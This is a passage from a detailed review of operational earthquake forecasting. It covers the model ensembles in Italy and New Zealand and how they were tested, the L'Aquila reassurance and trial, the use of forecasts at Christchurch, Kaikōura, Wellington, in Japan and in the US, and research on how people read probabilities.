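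The Italian forecast uses three models: an ETAS model, a close relative called ETES (Epidemic-Type Earthquake Sequence), and a version of STEP. Scientists calibrated them on Italian earthquakes from April 2005 to April 2009. Unlike the American service, the Italian one does not adjust the models' productivity to a new sequence.

The system weights each model by its past skill, in inverse proportion to its log-likelihood penalty. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* reports average penalties of 2.71, 2.80 and 3.02 for the three models between 2005 and 2020, which give weights of 35%, 34% and 31%. These weights are almost equal even though the differences in skill are large over 15 years. Weighting the models directly by their likelihood would give nearly all the weight to the best one.

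Near-equal weights protect the service if the leading model fails in the next sequence, but they also keep weaker models influential. Mizrahi and colleagues say the aim is an ensemble that is never much worse than its best member, since nobody knows in advance which member will be best.

INGV sets no limit on the number of models, but any new candidate must first go through at least one CSEP experiment. In CSEP's prospective tests of one-day forecasts, the individual models agreed with the observed numbers and magnitudes of earthquakes. The ETAS model and the ensemble also agreed with the observed locations.

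### Missing earthquakes in central Italy

INGV tests the forecasts it has issued as well as the models behind them. Mizrahi and colleagues summarise an evaluation, led by INGV seismologist Ilaria Spassiani, of the forecasts for magnitude 4 and larger from 2013 to 2020. Her team compared the number of cells and weeks that had an earthquake with the number implied by the probabilities. They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no outcomes from the forecasts to find the plausible range for that number. They also used measures from weather forecasting that treat each probability above a chosen level as an alarm and count hits, misses and false alarms.

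The system did well in almost every analysis, but it forecast too few earthquakes during part of the central Italian sequence of 2016 and 2017. Many small earthquakes were missing from the catalogue, and each missing earthquake lowers an ETAS forecast.

Small earthquakes can matter a great deal in such models. In New Zealand's ETAS model, b is 1.11, so earthquakes become about 13 times as numerous with each unit decrease in magnitude. Its α is 0.67, so an earthquake one unit smaller triggers about 4.7 times fewer aftershocks. Together, the smaller earthquakes therefore trigger about 2.8 times as many aftershocks as those one unit larger. The model forecast too few aftershocks for about the first day and a half after the magnitude 7.8 Kaikōura earthquake of November 2016.

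At the time of the 2024 review, INGV was correcting the catalogue by hand immediately after a large earthquake. In 2021 Angela Stallone and Giuseppe Falcone, who helped build the ETES model, proposed an automatic correction, but INGV had not yet added it to the service in 2024. The USGS already had an automatic correction in its forecasts.

### Scoring the Italian models again

The system stores each model's forecasts as well as the ensemble's, so researchers can compare them. Jonas Brehmer and colleagues did this in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*. His coauthors included Warner Marzocchi, who helped develop the Italian service. They scored forecasts for 5,514 days between 2005 and 2020 in 8,993 cells, nearly 50 million forecasts in all. They also tested an alternative ensemble that sets its weights by logistic regression.

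| Forecast | Poisson score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| ETAS | 2.71 | 0.8407 |
| ETES | 2.80 | 0.8459 |
| STEP | 3.02 | 0.8465 |
| Ensemble in service | 2.73 | 0.8437 |
| Alternative ensemble | 2.69 | 0.8421 |

Lower scores are better. The operational ensemble came close to its best member on both measures but did not beat it, which matches INGV's aim. All three members build on the clustering of past earthquakes and their forecasts are strongly correlated, so averaging them gains little. A model based on different evidence might help more, if it passed the CSEP requirement.

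The alternative ensemble has the best Poisson score and ETAS the best quadratic score. Brehmer and colleagues show that each score amounts to an average over users with different thresholds for action. The quadratic score gives every threshold the same weight. The Poisson score weights a threshold θ by 1/θ, so a threshold of 0.1% counts a hundred times as much as one of 10%. The thresholds for the low-cost measures that Douglas and Azarbakht studied were mostly below 1%, so the Poisson score is probably more relevant to them, which favors the alternative ensemble. The difference is small, however, and this is only partly a test on new earthquakes, because about four of the 15 years fall within the models' calibration period.

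The same analysis found that several of the models were poorly calibrated, meaning that earthquakes did not occur at the rates the models forecast. This is compatible with Spassiani's favourable result, because a total can be right when forecasts that are too high in some cells offset others that are too low. A user in one town, however, needs the local figure to be right.

### From earthquakes to losses

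A mayor who reads that there is a 1% chance of a magnitude 5.5 earthquake also needs to know what it would do to the town. Operational earthquake loss forecasting estimates these effects. For each cell of the forecast, a model estimates the shaking that earthquakes there would cause at each settlement, then the damage to each type of building, and then the number of people hurt. Weighting these results by the forecast and adding them up over all cells and magnitudes gives the expected loss for the week.

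Italy's prototype, Mantis-K, takes the rates of magnitude 4 and larger earthquakes from INGV's system each day and after each earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or larger. It combines them with a national inventory of residential buildings to calculate the expected numbers of unusable and collapsed buildings, injuries and deaths. For the 2012 sequence in the Pollino mountains, in southern Italy, its developers divided the expected deaths by the number of residents to get each person's weekly risk of dying, and mapped this risk at different distances from the centre of the sequence.

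The forecast provides close to what the cost–loss rule requires, because it includes both the probability and the size of the loss. If a town of 50,000 people has an expected 0.05 deaths in the coming week, each resident's risk is one in a million, and a planner can compare that with other risks or with the cost of a protective measure. The forecast covers damage to homes, so a hospital or factory would require a separate calculation.

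Loss forecasts carry over errors in the earthquake rates and add others. If INGV's rates are half what they should be, as can happen when small earthquakes are missing, the expected losses are also half what they should be. The standard methods assume that owners have repaired their buildings since the last earthquake, but damage accumulates during a sequence, and a cracked house may collapse in shaking that it would have survived a month earlier. Evacuation, by contrast, reduces casualties because fewer people are inside the buildings. Mizrahi and colleagues say that engineers need models that track both accumulating damage and evacuation.

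Loss forecasts are also much harder to check than earthquake forecasts. Most weeks have no deaths, and one earthquake in a bad place can account for nearly all the losses in a decade. Researchers would need many decades of Mantis-K's forecasts to tell whether they are right on average. For now, they can test the parts separately, for example by comparing the building model with damage surveys after real earthquakes.

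### One earthquake, thirty-seven forecasts

Archives contain far more forecasts than independent tests because the forecasts overlap. For example, if a magnitude 6 aftershock strikes 99.5 days after an American mainshock, it falls within the following numbers of archived forecasts on the 2021 schedule.

| Length of forecast | Forecasts that include the aftershock |
|---|---|
| One day | 0 |
| One week | 1 |
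| One month | 5 |
| One year | 37 |

If a researcher scored overlapping forecasts separately, a single aftershock would count 37 times for the year-long forecasts. The day-long forecasts instead leave gaps, covering only one day in seven after day 28. In Italy, each earthquake falls within seven consecutive midnight forecasts. Spassiani's team revised the standard number test to allow for this overlap. Brehmer and colleagues scored only the midnight forecasts, leaving out those issued immediately after earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 or larger. That gave them evenly spaced data but excluded the updates that officials would be most likely to consult in a crisis.

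Like CSEP's data, the archives contain few large earthquakes. If a service gave a 1% weekly chance of a damaging earthquake and the true chance was 2%, a thousand separate weeks with that forecast would bring about 20 such earthquakes instead of 10. Collecting those weeks would take 19 years even if the forecast never fell below 1%.

The archived forecasts also reflect analysts' decisions. *New Analyst GUI For Operational Aftershock Forecasting* (Barall, 2026) describes software that lets an analyst adjust parameters, choose options and send commands to the servers. A good score may therefore reflect an analyst's judgement as much as the model. Comparing archived ETAS forecasts with archived Reasenberg–Jones forecasts would also be unfair, because analysts in Puerto Rico switched to ETAS after the simpler Reasenberg–Jones model had run into problems. Researchers can avoid this by running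 both models on the same data, as Hardebeck and colleagues planned for Ridgecrest. Outside researchers can do the same because the USGS has made its code and past forecasts public, but INGV restricts its code to authorised users.

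## How forecasts were used in earthquake crises

The archives hold the forecasts that agencies issued, but not how mayors, engineers or families used them, so researchers rely on accounts of individual crises. From these accounts, researchers can establish that somebody acted on a forecast, or that a service had no model for the situation it faced. They can rarely establish that a probability was right, because the earthquake either happened or did not. They also cannot show that a decision was better than the alternative, because nobody can rerun the crisis without the forecast. The well-known cases are not a fair sample, because people tend to write up crises in which something went badly wrong or a forecast visibly mattered.

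### L'Aquila: reassurance in place of a forecast

Small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila in January 2009. Residents felt several of them, and the authorities evacuated schools. Gioacchino Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, began to issue predictions based on radon measurements from detectors he had designed. The media reported the predictions widely, and some people left their towns. At least two of the predictions were false alarms, and Jordan and colleagues found no evidence that he gave the authorities a valid prediction of the large earthquake that followed.

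Officials replied that there was no validated way to predict earthquakes, that swarms were common in this part of Italy and that the probability of a much larger earthquake remained small. Jordan (2013), in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, called these assurances technically correct, but the public remained concerned. On 31 March the Civil Protection Department convened its expert panel, the Major Risks Commission, in L'Aquila. In a wiretapped call before the meeting, the head of the department, Guido Bertolaso, told a local official that "we want to reassure the public" and described the meeting as "more of a media operation". He expected the experts to explain that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors are better than none because they release energy.

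The panel concluded only that a series of small earthquakes was not a sure sign of a strong one. But the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had already told a press conference that scientists saw "no danger, because there is an ongoing discharge of energy".

That statement was wrong in two ways. First, the energy of an earthquake grows about 32-fold with each unit of magnitude, so one earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases as much as roughly 2,800 of magnitude 4. A hundred tremors of magnitude 4 would have released less than 4% of that energy. Second, because earthquakes cluster, the tremors had raised the probability of a large one, perhaps a hundredfold by Jordan's estimate, though it was still very unlikely. Jordan estimated that, a week before the earthquake, raising an alarm was over a hundred times more likely to be a mistake than not raising one.

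Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a magnitude 3.9 earthquake shook the city. Vincenzo Vittorini discussed with his wife and nine-year-old daughter whether to spend the night outside, as is the custom there after a tremor. He remembered the official statements that each shock made a large one less likely, and persuaded them to stay inside. At 3:32 a.m. their building collapsed, killing his wife, his daughter and five other people.

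It is hard to say what a published forecast would have changed for the family. If the chance of a large earthquake in those days was about 0.1%, and such an earthquake would kill about 0.4% of the residents, the average resident's risk of dying was about four in a million. People in weak buildings faced a higher risk, but few would see such a figure as a reason to sleep in the car. But spending a night outdoors took little effort, and many residents were already inclined to do so. The reassurance removed their reason to. L'Aquila is therefore much stronger evidence that false reassurance does harm than that a correct forecast would have saved lives.

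### The trial and its outcome

In June 2010 prosecutors indicted De Bernardinis and six scientists for manslaughter. The court documents called the panel's risk assessment "generic and ineffective" and said it had given the public incomplete and contradictory information. Scientific societies around the world protested that Italy was punishing scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, which was not the accusation in the documents. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that the prosecution linked the defendants to 29 of the 309 deaths.

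On 22 October 2012 the judge, Marco Billi, convicted all seven defendants and sentenced each to six years in prison. In his 943-page explanation of the verdict, according to Physics World, he blamed them for their "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media operation. In November 2014 an appeal court overturned the convictions of the six scientists and cut the sentence of De Bernardinis, the official who had told the public that there was no danger, to two years. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015. By INGV's account, it rejected every appeal by the prosecution and the victims' families and upheld the finding that the six had committed no crime. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

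### What the international commission recommended

The government authorised an international commission within weeks of the earthquake, and its ten experts from nine countries released their findings on 2 October 2009. In later statistical checks, the daily forecasts that INGV had begun the morning after the earthquake matched the sequence well.

Jordan, who chaired the commission, thought that officials at L'Aquila had let themselves be drawn into the yes-or-no question of whether a larger earthquake would come, which nobody could answer. He thought the main lesson was that scientists should state how likely an earthquake is, while civil authorities should weigh the consequences of a false alarm against those of doing nothing. Probabilities make that separation possible because a scientist can give one without deciding whether anybody should act.

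The commission therefore recommended that the public have an open and authoritative source of short-term probabilities. Agencies should publish these regularly, even in quiet periods, because a crisis is a bad time to introduce a new kind of information. Operational models should pass retrospective tests and undergo continuous prospective testing, for which the commission named CSEP. Officials should agree in advance on standard alert procedures, with probability thresholds based on costs and benefits. The commission also wrote that the added benefits of short-term forecasts for civil protection "have not been convincingly demonstrated".

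Italy built the models and tests that the commission asked for, but not the open source of information for the public. As of 2024, according to Mizrahi and colleagues, the Major Risks Commission received maps for its regular reviews of seismic activity and daily reports during important sequences. The Civil Protection Department had also recently begun to pass forecasts to regional governments, to help them manage sequences and to start a discussion of how to use the information. Under these arrangements, residents living through a new swarm would learn the probability only if an official decided to tell them. The trial is a major reason for these restrictions. Scientists and officials now want legal protection before they make any public statement of this kind, and nine years after the acquittals, Italian law was still unclear about who is responsible for what.

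Jordan, who sat on California's earthquake prediction council, admitted that its procedures, like Italy's, did not meet the commission's standards.

### Christchurch: a forecast in the building standard

New Zealand has published its forecasts since September 2010, when a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Darfield, 37 kilometres west of the centre of Christchurch. Seismologists had rated the region's hazard as moderate. The Darfield earthquake killed nobody, but on 22 February 2011 a magnitude 6.2 earthquake ruptured a fault to within about four kilometres of the city centre and killed 185 people. Shaking in the city centre was about double the level the national standard required ordinary buildings to withstand. Owners and engineers then had to decide how strongly to rebuild while the earthquakes continued.

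The New Zealand standard scales the design shaking for each place by a number called the hazard factor, Z. It normally comes from a long-term model in which every year is alike. McVerry, Gerstenberger and colleagues (2012), in *Design Spectra for the Reconstruction of Christchurch*, describe how the state research institute GNS Science recalculated Z with forecasting models, perhaps the first time that anyone had used such models for engineering design. For the first year they used STEP alone, because aftershocks dominated the hazard. For each later year, and for each map cell and band of magnitude, they did the following:

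1. They averaged the rate from STEP with the rate from EEPAS (Every Earthquake a Precursor According to Scale), a model that treats a rise in smaller earthquakes as a sign of larger ones in the following months and years.
2. They compared this average with the constant rate from a map of past earthquakes, and kept the higher of the two.
3. They added up the rates for 50 years, the usual design life of a building, and divided by 50.

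The constant model takes over after 15 to 20 years. In May 2011 the Department of Building and Housing raised Z for Christchurch by 36%, from 0.22 to 0.3. It also raised the multiplier for the milder, more frequent shaking after which a building should still be usable, from 0.25 to 0.33. Together the two changes increased the requirement for this milder shaking by 80%.

Forecasting models account for only part of the increase. The same calculation also assumed shallower earthquakes, and stronger shaking from each one, than the national model did, because the recorded shaking had been so violent. Leaving out earthquakes below magnitude 5.5 lowered the estimate. The team did this partly because engineers advised that these earthquakes seldom do significant damage to buildings that meet the standard. The 50-year average is a compromise that understates the hazard in the first years, when aftershocks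 are most frequent, and overstates it later.

The engineers who used the numbers also influenced them. They wanted to keep the standard's curve for how shaking varies with a building's natural period of vibration, although the new calculations gave a more sharply peaked one. The standard curve implied a peak ground acceleration of 0.34 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, while the models gave 0.6 g. GNS therefore supplied separate values for structures, for soil that might liquefy and for slopes that might shed rocks. For the next revision, a panel of experts weighted the component models using structured expert elicitation, in which each expert first answers test questions with known answers, and the judgments of those who do well count for more.

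### Kaikōura: what the public saw

The magnitude 7.8 Kaikōura earthquake struck the north-east of the South Island on 14 November 2016. It killed two people, cut off the town of Kaikōura and damaged buildings in Wellington, across the strait. By then GNS had a working routine for forecasts. It shares them first with its duty staff, then with the national emergency agency, and then with the public on the website of GeoNet, New Zealand's earthquake monitoring service. A GNS seismologist also sits in the national crisis centre during a major response. Unlike the USGS, GNS has no fixed timetable for updating forecasts, but it does so at least daily at first and less often as the sequence fades.

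The forecasts came as tables of expected earthquakes, maps of the chance of strong shaking, and written scenarios. On 15 November GeoNet gave a 37% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.0 to 6.9 within a day, according to The Spinoff's *Kaikoura aftershocks* (2016). Three days later the chance of one of magnitude 7 or larger within 30 days was 25%, as The Spinoff reported. Two weeks after the earthquake, GeoNet published these probabilities of at least one earthquake in each range:

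| Period from 28 November 2016 | Magnitude 5.0–5.9 | Magnitude 6.0–6.9 | Magnitude 7 or larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 98% | 41% | 5% |
| 30 days | over 99% | 77% | 14% |
| 365 days | over 99% | 98% | 32% |

The 30-day probability of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or larger had fallen from 25% to 14% in ten days. Much of the drop was normal aftershock decay, but GNS was also changing its methods. Rhoades, Gerstenberger and colleagues (2017) explain in *Earthquake forecasts and their applications following the M7.8 2016 Kaikoura earthquake* that the first forecasts used the simple Omori decay, that GNS began using STEP after two days, and that the monthly and yearly forecasts used a hybrid of short-, medium- and long-term models. GNS also revised the magnitude of the first earthquake and replaced the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial to get more realistic ranges. People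 who saw only the percentages could not tell how much of the drop came from the changes in method, and Rhoades and colleagues list explaining these changes to the public among the challenges of the response.

The scenarios gave the same information in words. In January 2017, the most likely scenario, with a probability of about 70% over the next year, was that aftershocks would become less frequent and none would reach magnitude 7. The second, at about 25%, was an earthquake between magnitude 7 and 7.8, the size of the first earthquake. GeoNet compared this scenario with the 1931 Hawke's Bay sequence, in which a magnitude 7.3 aftershock came about two weeks after a magnitude 7.8 earthquake. The third, at 5%, was an earthquake larger than magnitude 7.8.

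The two short-term models in the hybrid made opposite errors at Kaikōura. STEP can tune its parameters to a sequence once the catalogue holds at least 100 earthquakes above the magnitude of completeness. At Kaikōura, STEP could not estimate that magnitude reliably, so GNS fixed it at 3.95 by hand. STEP kept its generic parameters and forecast too many earthquakes. ETAS forecast too few at first because small aftershocks were missing from the catalogue. GNS eventually used both models for the short-term part of the hybrid, so the errors partly cancelled, but one sequence is not enough evidence that they will cancel in others. The hybrid then takes the highest rate among its short-, medium- and long-term parts. This guards against missing a danger that appears in only one part, but it also pushes the forecast upwards. Even if each of the three estimates is right on average, random variation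 makes the highest one too high on average.

A year after the earthquake, GNS advised the government that the activity was consistent with its forecasts. *Modelling time-dependent hazard for central New Zealand* (Gerstenberger, Litchfield and colleagues, 2018) described the aftershocks as light to date. Both are informal assessments. Mizrahi and colleagues report that GNS has tested its models extensively but not the forecasts it issued, which overlap, cover periods from a day to a century and concern earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above, of which there are few. GNS has also not kept these forecasts in a well-structured archive. The table of 28 November gave a 68% probability that no earthquake of magnitude 7 or larger would follow in the region within the year, and none did.

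### A number that no model could supply

Within ten days of the earthquake, GPS stations showed slow-slip events on parts of the Hikurangi subduction zone, the boundary where the Pacific Plate slides under the North Island. In a slow-slip event, a fault slips over days or weeks without shaking. The slip adds stress to the neighbouring section, where the plates are stuck together and might break loose in a very large earthquake. None of GNS's forecasting models included slow slip. GNS told the civil defence ministry about its concern on 25 November and soon realised that the ministry expected a formal estimate.

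GNS gathered the available evidence and asked experts to estimate the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 or larger within a year of 1 December 2016. Each expert independently gave a best estimate and 90% bounds. GNS collected the answers within a day of the workshop, asked no test questions, and gave all answers equal weight. The average was 5%, with a range of 2% to 8%.

Little (2016) made the estimate public on 9 December in a GeoNet article, *What do these slow-slip events mean for future large earthquakes?* Little wrote that 5% was about six times the level before the earthquake and only slightly above the level caused by the Kaikōura earthquake alone. In later slides, GNS Science called the same 5% about ten times the normal level and almost double the statistical forecast. The slides also give the normal chance as 0.5% to 0.8% a year, and 5% is ten times the low end of that range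 and about six times the high end. The estimate covered a larger area than the ordinary aftershock forecasts, including the lower half of the North Island, so the two are hard to compare. Little also told readers that the uncertainties were large and that hundreds of slow-slip events around the world had not set off a large earthquake.

No earthquake of that size struck in the following year. That was the most likely outcome whether the true chance was 2%, 5% or 8%, so it doesn't show whether the estimate was good. The episode shows how an operational demand can start a line of research, because a ministry needed a probability and the science to calculate it did not exist. GNS reopened the question at an earthquake conference in California in September 2017 and ran a structured elicitation that November, which added estimates for ten years and for magnitude 7. Scientists from Japan, Taiwan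 and the United States took part. According to GNS text reproduced by the consultancy Risk Frontiers, they used newly developed models of how slow slip changes the probability of earthquakes.

### Securing the brick facades of Wellington

The Kaikōura forecasts also led to the best-documented decision in the field. GNS and engineering researchers combined the aftershock forecast with models of how unreinforced brick buildings fail to estimate the added risk in Wellington. In December 2016 two engineering societies asked the building minister, Nick Smith, to make owners secure parapets and facades facing busy streets. Falling masonry had killed 39 people in Christchurch. Smith announced the rule in January 2017. Bell (2017) reported him as saying that Wellington, Lower Hutt and Blenheim faced eight times their normal earthquake risk, which would fall to about twice normal by the end of the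 year. Scientists had supplied the probability and a minister had decided what to do about it, as Jordan's commission had wanted.

Brunsdon, Ly and Filippova (2020) reported in *Post-implementation review of the Hurunui/Kaikōura Earthquakes Recovery (Unreinforced Masonry Buildings) Order 2017* that councils sent notices to the owners of 189 buildings, 119 of which needed work. Owners secured or strengthened 114 of these and demolished four. They spent NZ$9.77 million, and a public fund repaid NZ$3.08 million of it.

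The work came later than the government had planned. Owners had a year from March 2017, but engineers were hard to find. By the end of September 2017 the councils had lifted 41 notices, and only two owners had told them they intended to start work. Meanwhile the risk was falling. On GNS's map for September to December 2017, the chance of a significant earthquake was 1.2 to 1.4 times normal in Wellington and close to normal in Lower Hutt, the two cities with 185 of the 189 buildings. GNS expected the risk in the wider region to stay raised for at least another six months, and the government gave owners whose work was under way six more months to finish. Most of the work was therefore finished after most of the extra danger in those cities had passed.

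The work still has value, because a secured parapet stays secured. National rules would have required it within 7.5 years anyway, so the forecast brought it forward by several years. Whether this was worth the money was outside the scope of Brunsdon and colleagues' review, but it can be estimated roughly. GeoNet's *Earthquake forecasts* gives Wellington about a 3% chance of severe shaking within a year. With only one extra year of protection at that level of risk, spending NZ$9.77 million would have been worthwhile if the work prevented more than about NZ$330 million of loss in such shaking. That is over NZ$8 million for each death prevented, even if the work saved as many people as masonry killed in Christchurch. Each extra year of protection lowers these figures. The review does show that a forecast can lead to a law with a deadline and that owners complied, but it cannot show how many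 lives the work saved.

The forecasts were also used for long-term planning. GNS built a time-varying hazard model to guide the rebuilding of the damaged road and railway in the upper South Island. Gerstenberger and colleagues expected the hazard in central New Zealand to stay raised for a decade or more, although the aftershocks had been light.

### Japan: a withdrawn forecast and a new kind of advisory

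The Japan Meteorological Agency had issued aftershock forecasts after 15 earthquakes by the time of the 2016 Kumamoto sequence. The larger earthquake in that sequence came second, which discredited the agency's procedure. The agency then stopped issuing forecasts for the first week, which removed the misleading number but left none for the most dangerous period.

Japan chose an alert with a fixed trigger for the Nankai Trough, a subduction zone off its southern coast. An earthquake of magnitude 7 or larger inside the zone where planners expect a giant earthquake leads to a "megaquake advisory". The trough's largest earthquakes have magnitudes between 8 and 9 and come every 100 to 200 years, sometimes in pairs. The Cabinet Office uses two such pairs to explain the alert in a leaflet. The second earthquake came about 32 hours after the first in 1854, and about two years after the first in the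 1940s.

The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first Nankai Trough megaquake advisory on 8 August 2024, two and a half hours after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Miyazaki, Kyushu. The government told 707 municipalities to review their preparations, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia. Ehime Prefecture's *Requests Following the Hyuganada Sea Earthquake and Nankai Trough Megaquake Advisory* (2024) told residents that the risk was "relatively higher than usual" but that possibly nothing would happen. No giant earthquake had occurred when the agency lifted the advisory a week later.

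Hashimoto, a critic of the advisory system, told The Japan Times (2024) that the chance of a Nankai earthquake in the week covered by an advisory is only 0.5% to 0.6%. He argued that advisories based on such low odds could needlessly disrupt society and the economy, and that people would grow complacent if advisories became regular. One earthquake every 100 to 200 years is a chance of 0.01% to 0.02% a week, so his figure is still a probability gain of roughly 25 to 60. If his figure is right, about one advisory in 180 would be followed by a giant earthquake within the week.

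Toda, Stein and Sevilgen (2024), in *Japan's magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning*, doubted that this earthquake had raised the risk much. The section of the fault that broke has an earthquake of about magnitude 7 every 30 years or so, probably without setting off a giant one, and it may lie too far from the main rupture zone to have much effect there. In both of the Cabinet Office's examples, the first earthquake was itself one of the trough's great earthquakes, so the examples support an alert after a magnitude 8 much better than after a 7.1.

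Surveys give some evidence of what people did. The University of Tokyo questioned 5,600 people, and Jiji Press' *8割認知も2割「行動せず」 南海トラフ臨時情報* (2024) reported the results:

| Response to the August 2024 advisory | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Had seen or heard of it | 83.0% |
| Checked stocks of water, food and other supplies | 19.7% |
| Checked how to contact family | 9.2% |
| Checked that furniture would not fall | 8.1% |
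| Changed travel plans | 2.1% |
| Took no particular action | 21.0% |

Naoya Sekiya, a professor at the university's disaster information centre, thought people had given more weight to the official message that they could carry on with daily life than to the call for caution. He blamed the message's vagueness and said the government should have planned it better beforehand. In a separate internet survey, reported in *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*, Ohtani and Hayashi found that 25% of respondents took no action and that the advisory had little effect on preparedness.

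The most common actions are worth taking in any week, so if the advisory worked, it worked as the kind of reminder that Jordan and his colleagues had hoped for. The University of Tokyo figures are weak evidence of this effect, because news of a magnitude 7.1 earthquake would have led some people to check their cupboards without any advisory. The figures also do not measure financial losses. The 2.1% who changed their travel plans may be a small share of the public, but those changes may have caused a large loss for coastal hotels in a holiday week.

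Japan has since issued an advisory for another coast, off Hokkaido and Sanriku in the north. In *Survey and Analysis of Corporate and Organizational Responses*, Suzuki, Mizui and colleagues surveyed companies and other organisations about both advisories, which should help separate the effect of the advisory system from the circumstances of its first use.

### The United States: a template and two documented uses

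According to Mizrahi and colleagues, the USGS based its forecast communication largely on work done in New Zealand during and after the Canterbury earthquakes. That work had shown the importance of giving forecasts in both words and numbers, with an empathetic tone and advice on what to do. *Aftershock Forecasts Following the M7.0 Anchorage, Alaska Earthquake* (McBride, Hardebeck and Michael, 2019) describes the resulting template, which had to be ready within two hours of an earthquake, clear to residents and exact enough for engineers. Its first large test was the Anchorage earthquake of November 2018. The team followed media and social media coverage to see how people received the forecast, and proposed adding tables and graphics.

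Few documents record what American officials did with forecasts. USGS's *Next generation aftershock and earthquake forecasting methods and products*, a research notice from about 2020, states that the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the Navy, and state and local agencies have used them in planning. Its two examples are resuming operations at the Naval Air Weapons Station at China Lake, beside Ridgecrest, after the 2019 earthquakes, and drafting federal disaster declarations. For the declarations, it cites a USGS report on how long the Anchorage aftershocks might last. USGS wrote a similar report for Puerto Rico in 2020. These reports address when a sequence will end, while the standard forecast estimates how many earthquakes to expect by a given date.

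The China Lake example shows that the Navy consulted a forecast, but the notice does not give the probability that commanders saw, the level of risk they were willing to accept, or when they would have reopened the base without the forecast. Without those details, nobody can say whether the forecast changed the decision. The USGS evidently wanted to know more, since the same notice invites proposals for studies of how decision-makers in different communities find, understand and act on its forecasts.

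## What users need and how they read probabilities

Before the Canterbury earthquakes, researchers had hardly studied how people understand aftershock forecasts. *Long-term communication of aftershock forecasts* (Wein, McBride and colleagues, 2024) cites one exception, a study after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. Since 2013, social scientists in New Zealand, the United States and Europe have run workshops, surveys and experiments, often with the agencies that issue the forecasts. Most of the results concern what people say they want or how they interpret a number, and very few concern what people did in response to a forecast.

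### Canterbury: surprised by a one-in-two chance

In 2013, two and a half years after the Darfield earthquake, a team that included Wein held focus groups and interviews about the Canterbury forecasts. The participants included residents, reporters, politicians, emergency managers and structural engineers. They wanted the forecast as text, tables, graphs and maps, because they used it for different decisions. They also asked for simpler messages with local context, advice on what to do, and more technical detail for those who wanted it. Some were frustrated with the scientists for changing the probabilities, although the probabilities had to change as the sequence decayed.

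The researchers returned in October 2016 and held four workshops with 21 people. Three were Christchurch residents, seven emergency managers and six public health officials. The other five, mostly disaster researchers from Christchurch, met in Wellington. Eight months earlier, on 14 February, a magnitude 5.7 earthquake had brought down cliffs and damaged old facades in Christchurch. GNS Science had forecast a 50% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 5.0 to 5.9 in the region in the year from October 2015. The earthquake still surprised some residents and officials, because the last one above magnitude 5 had been four years earlier and many people had moved on.

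None of the participants said they had looked up the forecast around the time of the earthquake. One emergency manager who had expected such an earthquake remembered a scientist describing a sequence that dies away but spikes now and then. A public health official said the local government had not opened its emergency centre that day and later accepted that this was a mistake. Another said staff at a hospital had not followed their earthquake procedures properly, and thought this would not have happened in 2012.

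Participants asked GNS to remind them that the sequence was continuing, and one official suggested doing so every six months. Some also worried that false alarms would lead people to ignore later warnings. An official who found the probabilities reassuring said that regular forecasts made it easier to keep busy public figures ready for an emergency. By this account, a forecast can be useful even when it doesn't change anyone's decisions that week, because it reminds people of a risk they would otherwise forget.

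The sample was small and anyone who signed up could join. Few people from the 2013 study came back, partly because some had changed jobs and others worried less about aftershocks. The workshops therefore probably missed the people who paid least attention to forecasts, and some participants were guessing at what the rest of the public thought.

### Kaikōura: a survey of agency staff

About a month after the Kaikōura earthquake, Becker, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting for a fractured land*, surveyed staff at GNS Science and other agencies, including emergency managers, planners and responders. According to D'Maia Curry on PreventionWeb, most respondents had seen the forecasts and many had used them in decisions. At home, for example, they had thought about securing furniture or their houses' foundations, and talked more about preparing for earthquakes. Becker told Curry that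 people were "a lot more engaged with forecasts than we thought".

The respondents worked for a seismological institute or for agencies involved in the response, so they were probably more engaged than the general public. Even so, people from less technical agencies often struggled with the probabilities, and many did not know how to apply them during response and recovery. Becker and colleagues concluded that science agencies cannot expect non-technical users to understand and use forecasts without more support, such as advice on what to do. Wein told Curry that scientists had already used the lessons in forecasts for Alaska in 2018, California in 2019 and Puerto Rico in 2020.

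### A chance within a week is mostly a chance today

New Zealand researchers found that people who heard an aftershock could happen within the next week thought it less likely today or tomorrow than at the end of the week, so they delayed preparing. Reasenberg described a more extreme version of this mistake after Loma Prieta, when one person expected an aftershock only once the forecast period was over.

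Aftershocks are most frequent soon after the main earthquake. After a magnitude 6.5 earthquake in the Cook Strait area in July 2013, the forecast gave a 30% chance of another earthquake above magnitude 6.0 within a week, and a 20% chance within the first 24 hours. These figures put about 60% of the week's expected earthquakes of that size on the first day. Someone who spread the 30% evenly over the week would estimate about a 5% chance for the first day, a quarter of the forecast 20%.

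The shorter period is called an anchoring window. Emma Hudson-Doyle of Massey University and her colleagues surveyed around 200 people who had been in the south Wellington area during the 2013 earthquakes. The NZ Herald reported that the window helped people judge the risk for today and tomorrow more accurately. That result concerns how likely people thought an earthquake was, but Hudson-Doyle hopes the windows will also lead people to prepare promptly.

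Mizrahi and colleagues pass on advice from Hudson-Doyle's team to write "within the next week", because "in the next week" leads some readers to expect the earthquake at the end of the week. The survey also found that people who had felt the first earthquake, or had reacted to it with fear, were more likely to expect another, and that women expected aftershocks more than men did. Two people can therefore understand the same sentence correctly and still have different expectations.

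### Putting small percentages into words

The chance of a large earthquake is usually far below 30%, and small percentages are harder to interpret. Sarah Dryhurst and her colleagues tested different wordings for online forecasts with members of the public in several countries. According to Mizrahi and colleagues, the Dryhurst group's 2022 report recommends giving the percentage together with an expected frequency. Readers first see the chance for a named place and period. They then imagine 100,000 places with the same chance and read how many would have an earthquake and how many would not.

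The format works out as follows for three probabilities that forecasters have estimated:

| Situation | Chance | Places with an earthquake | Places without one |
|---|---|---|---|
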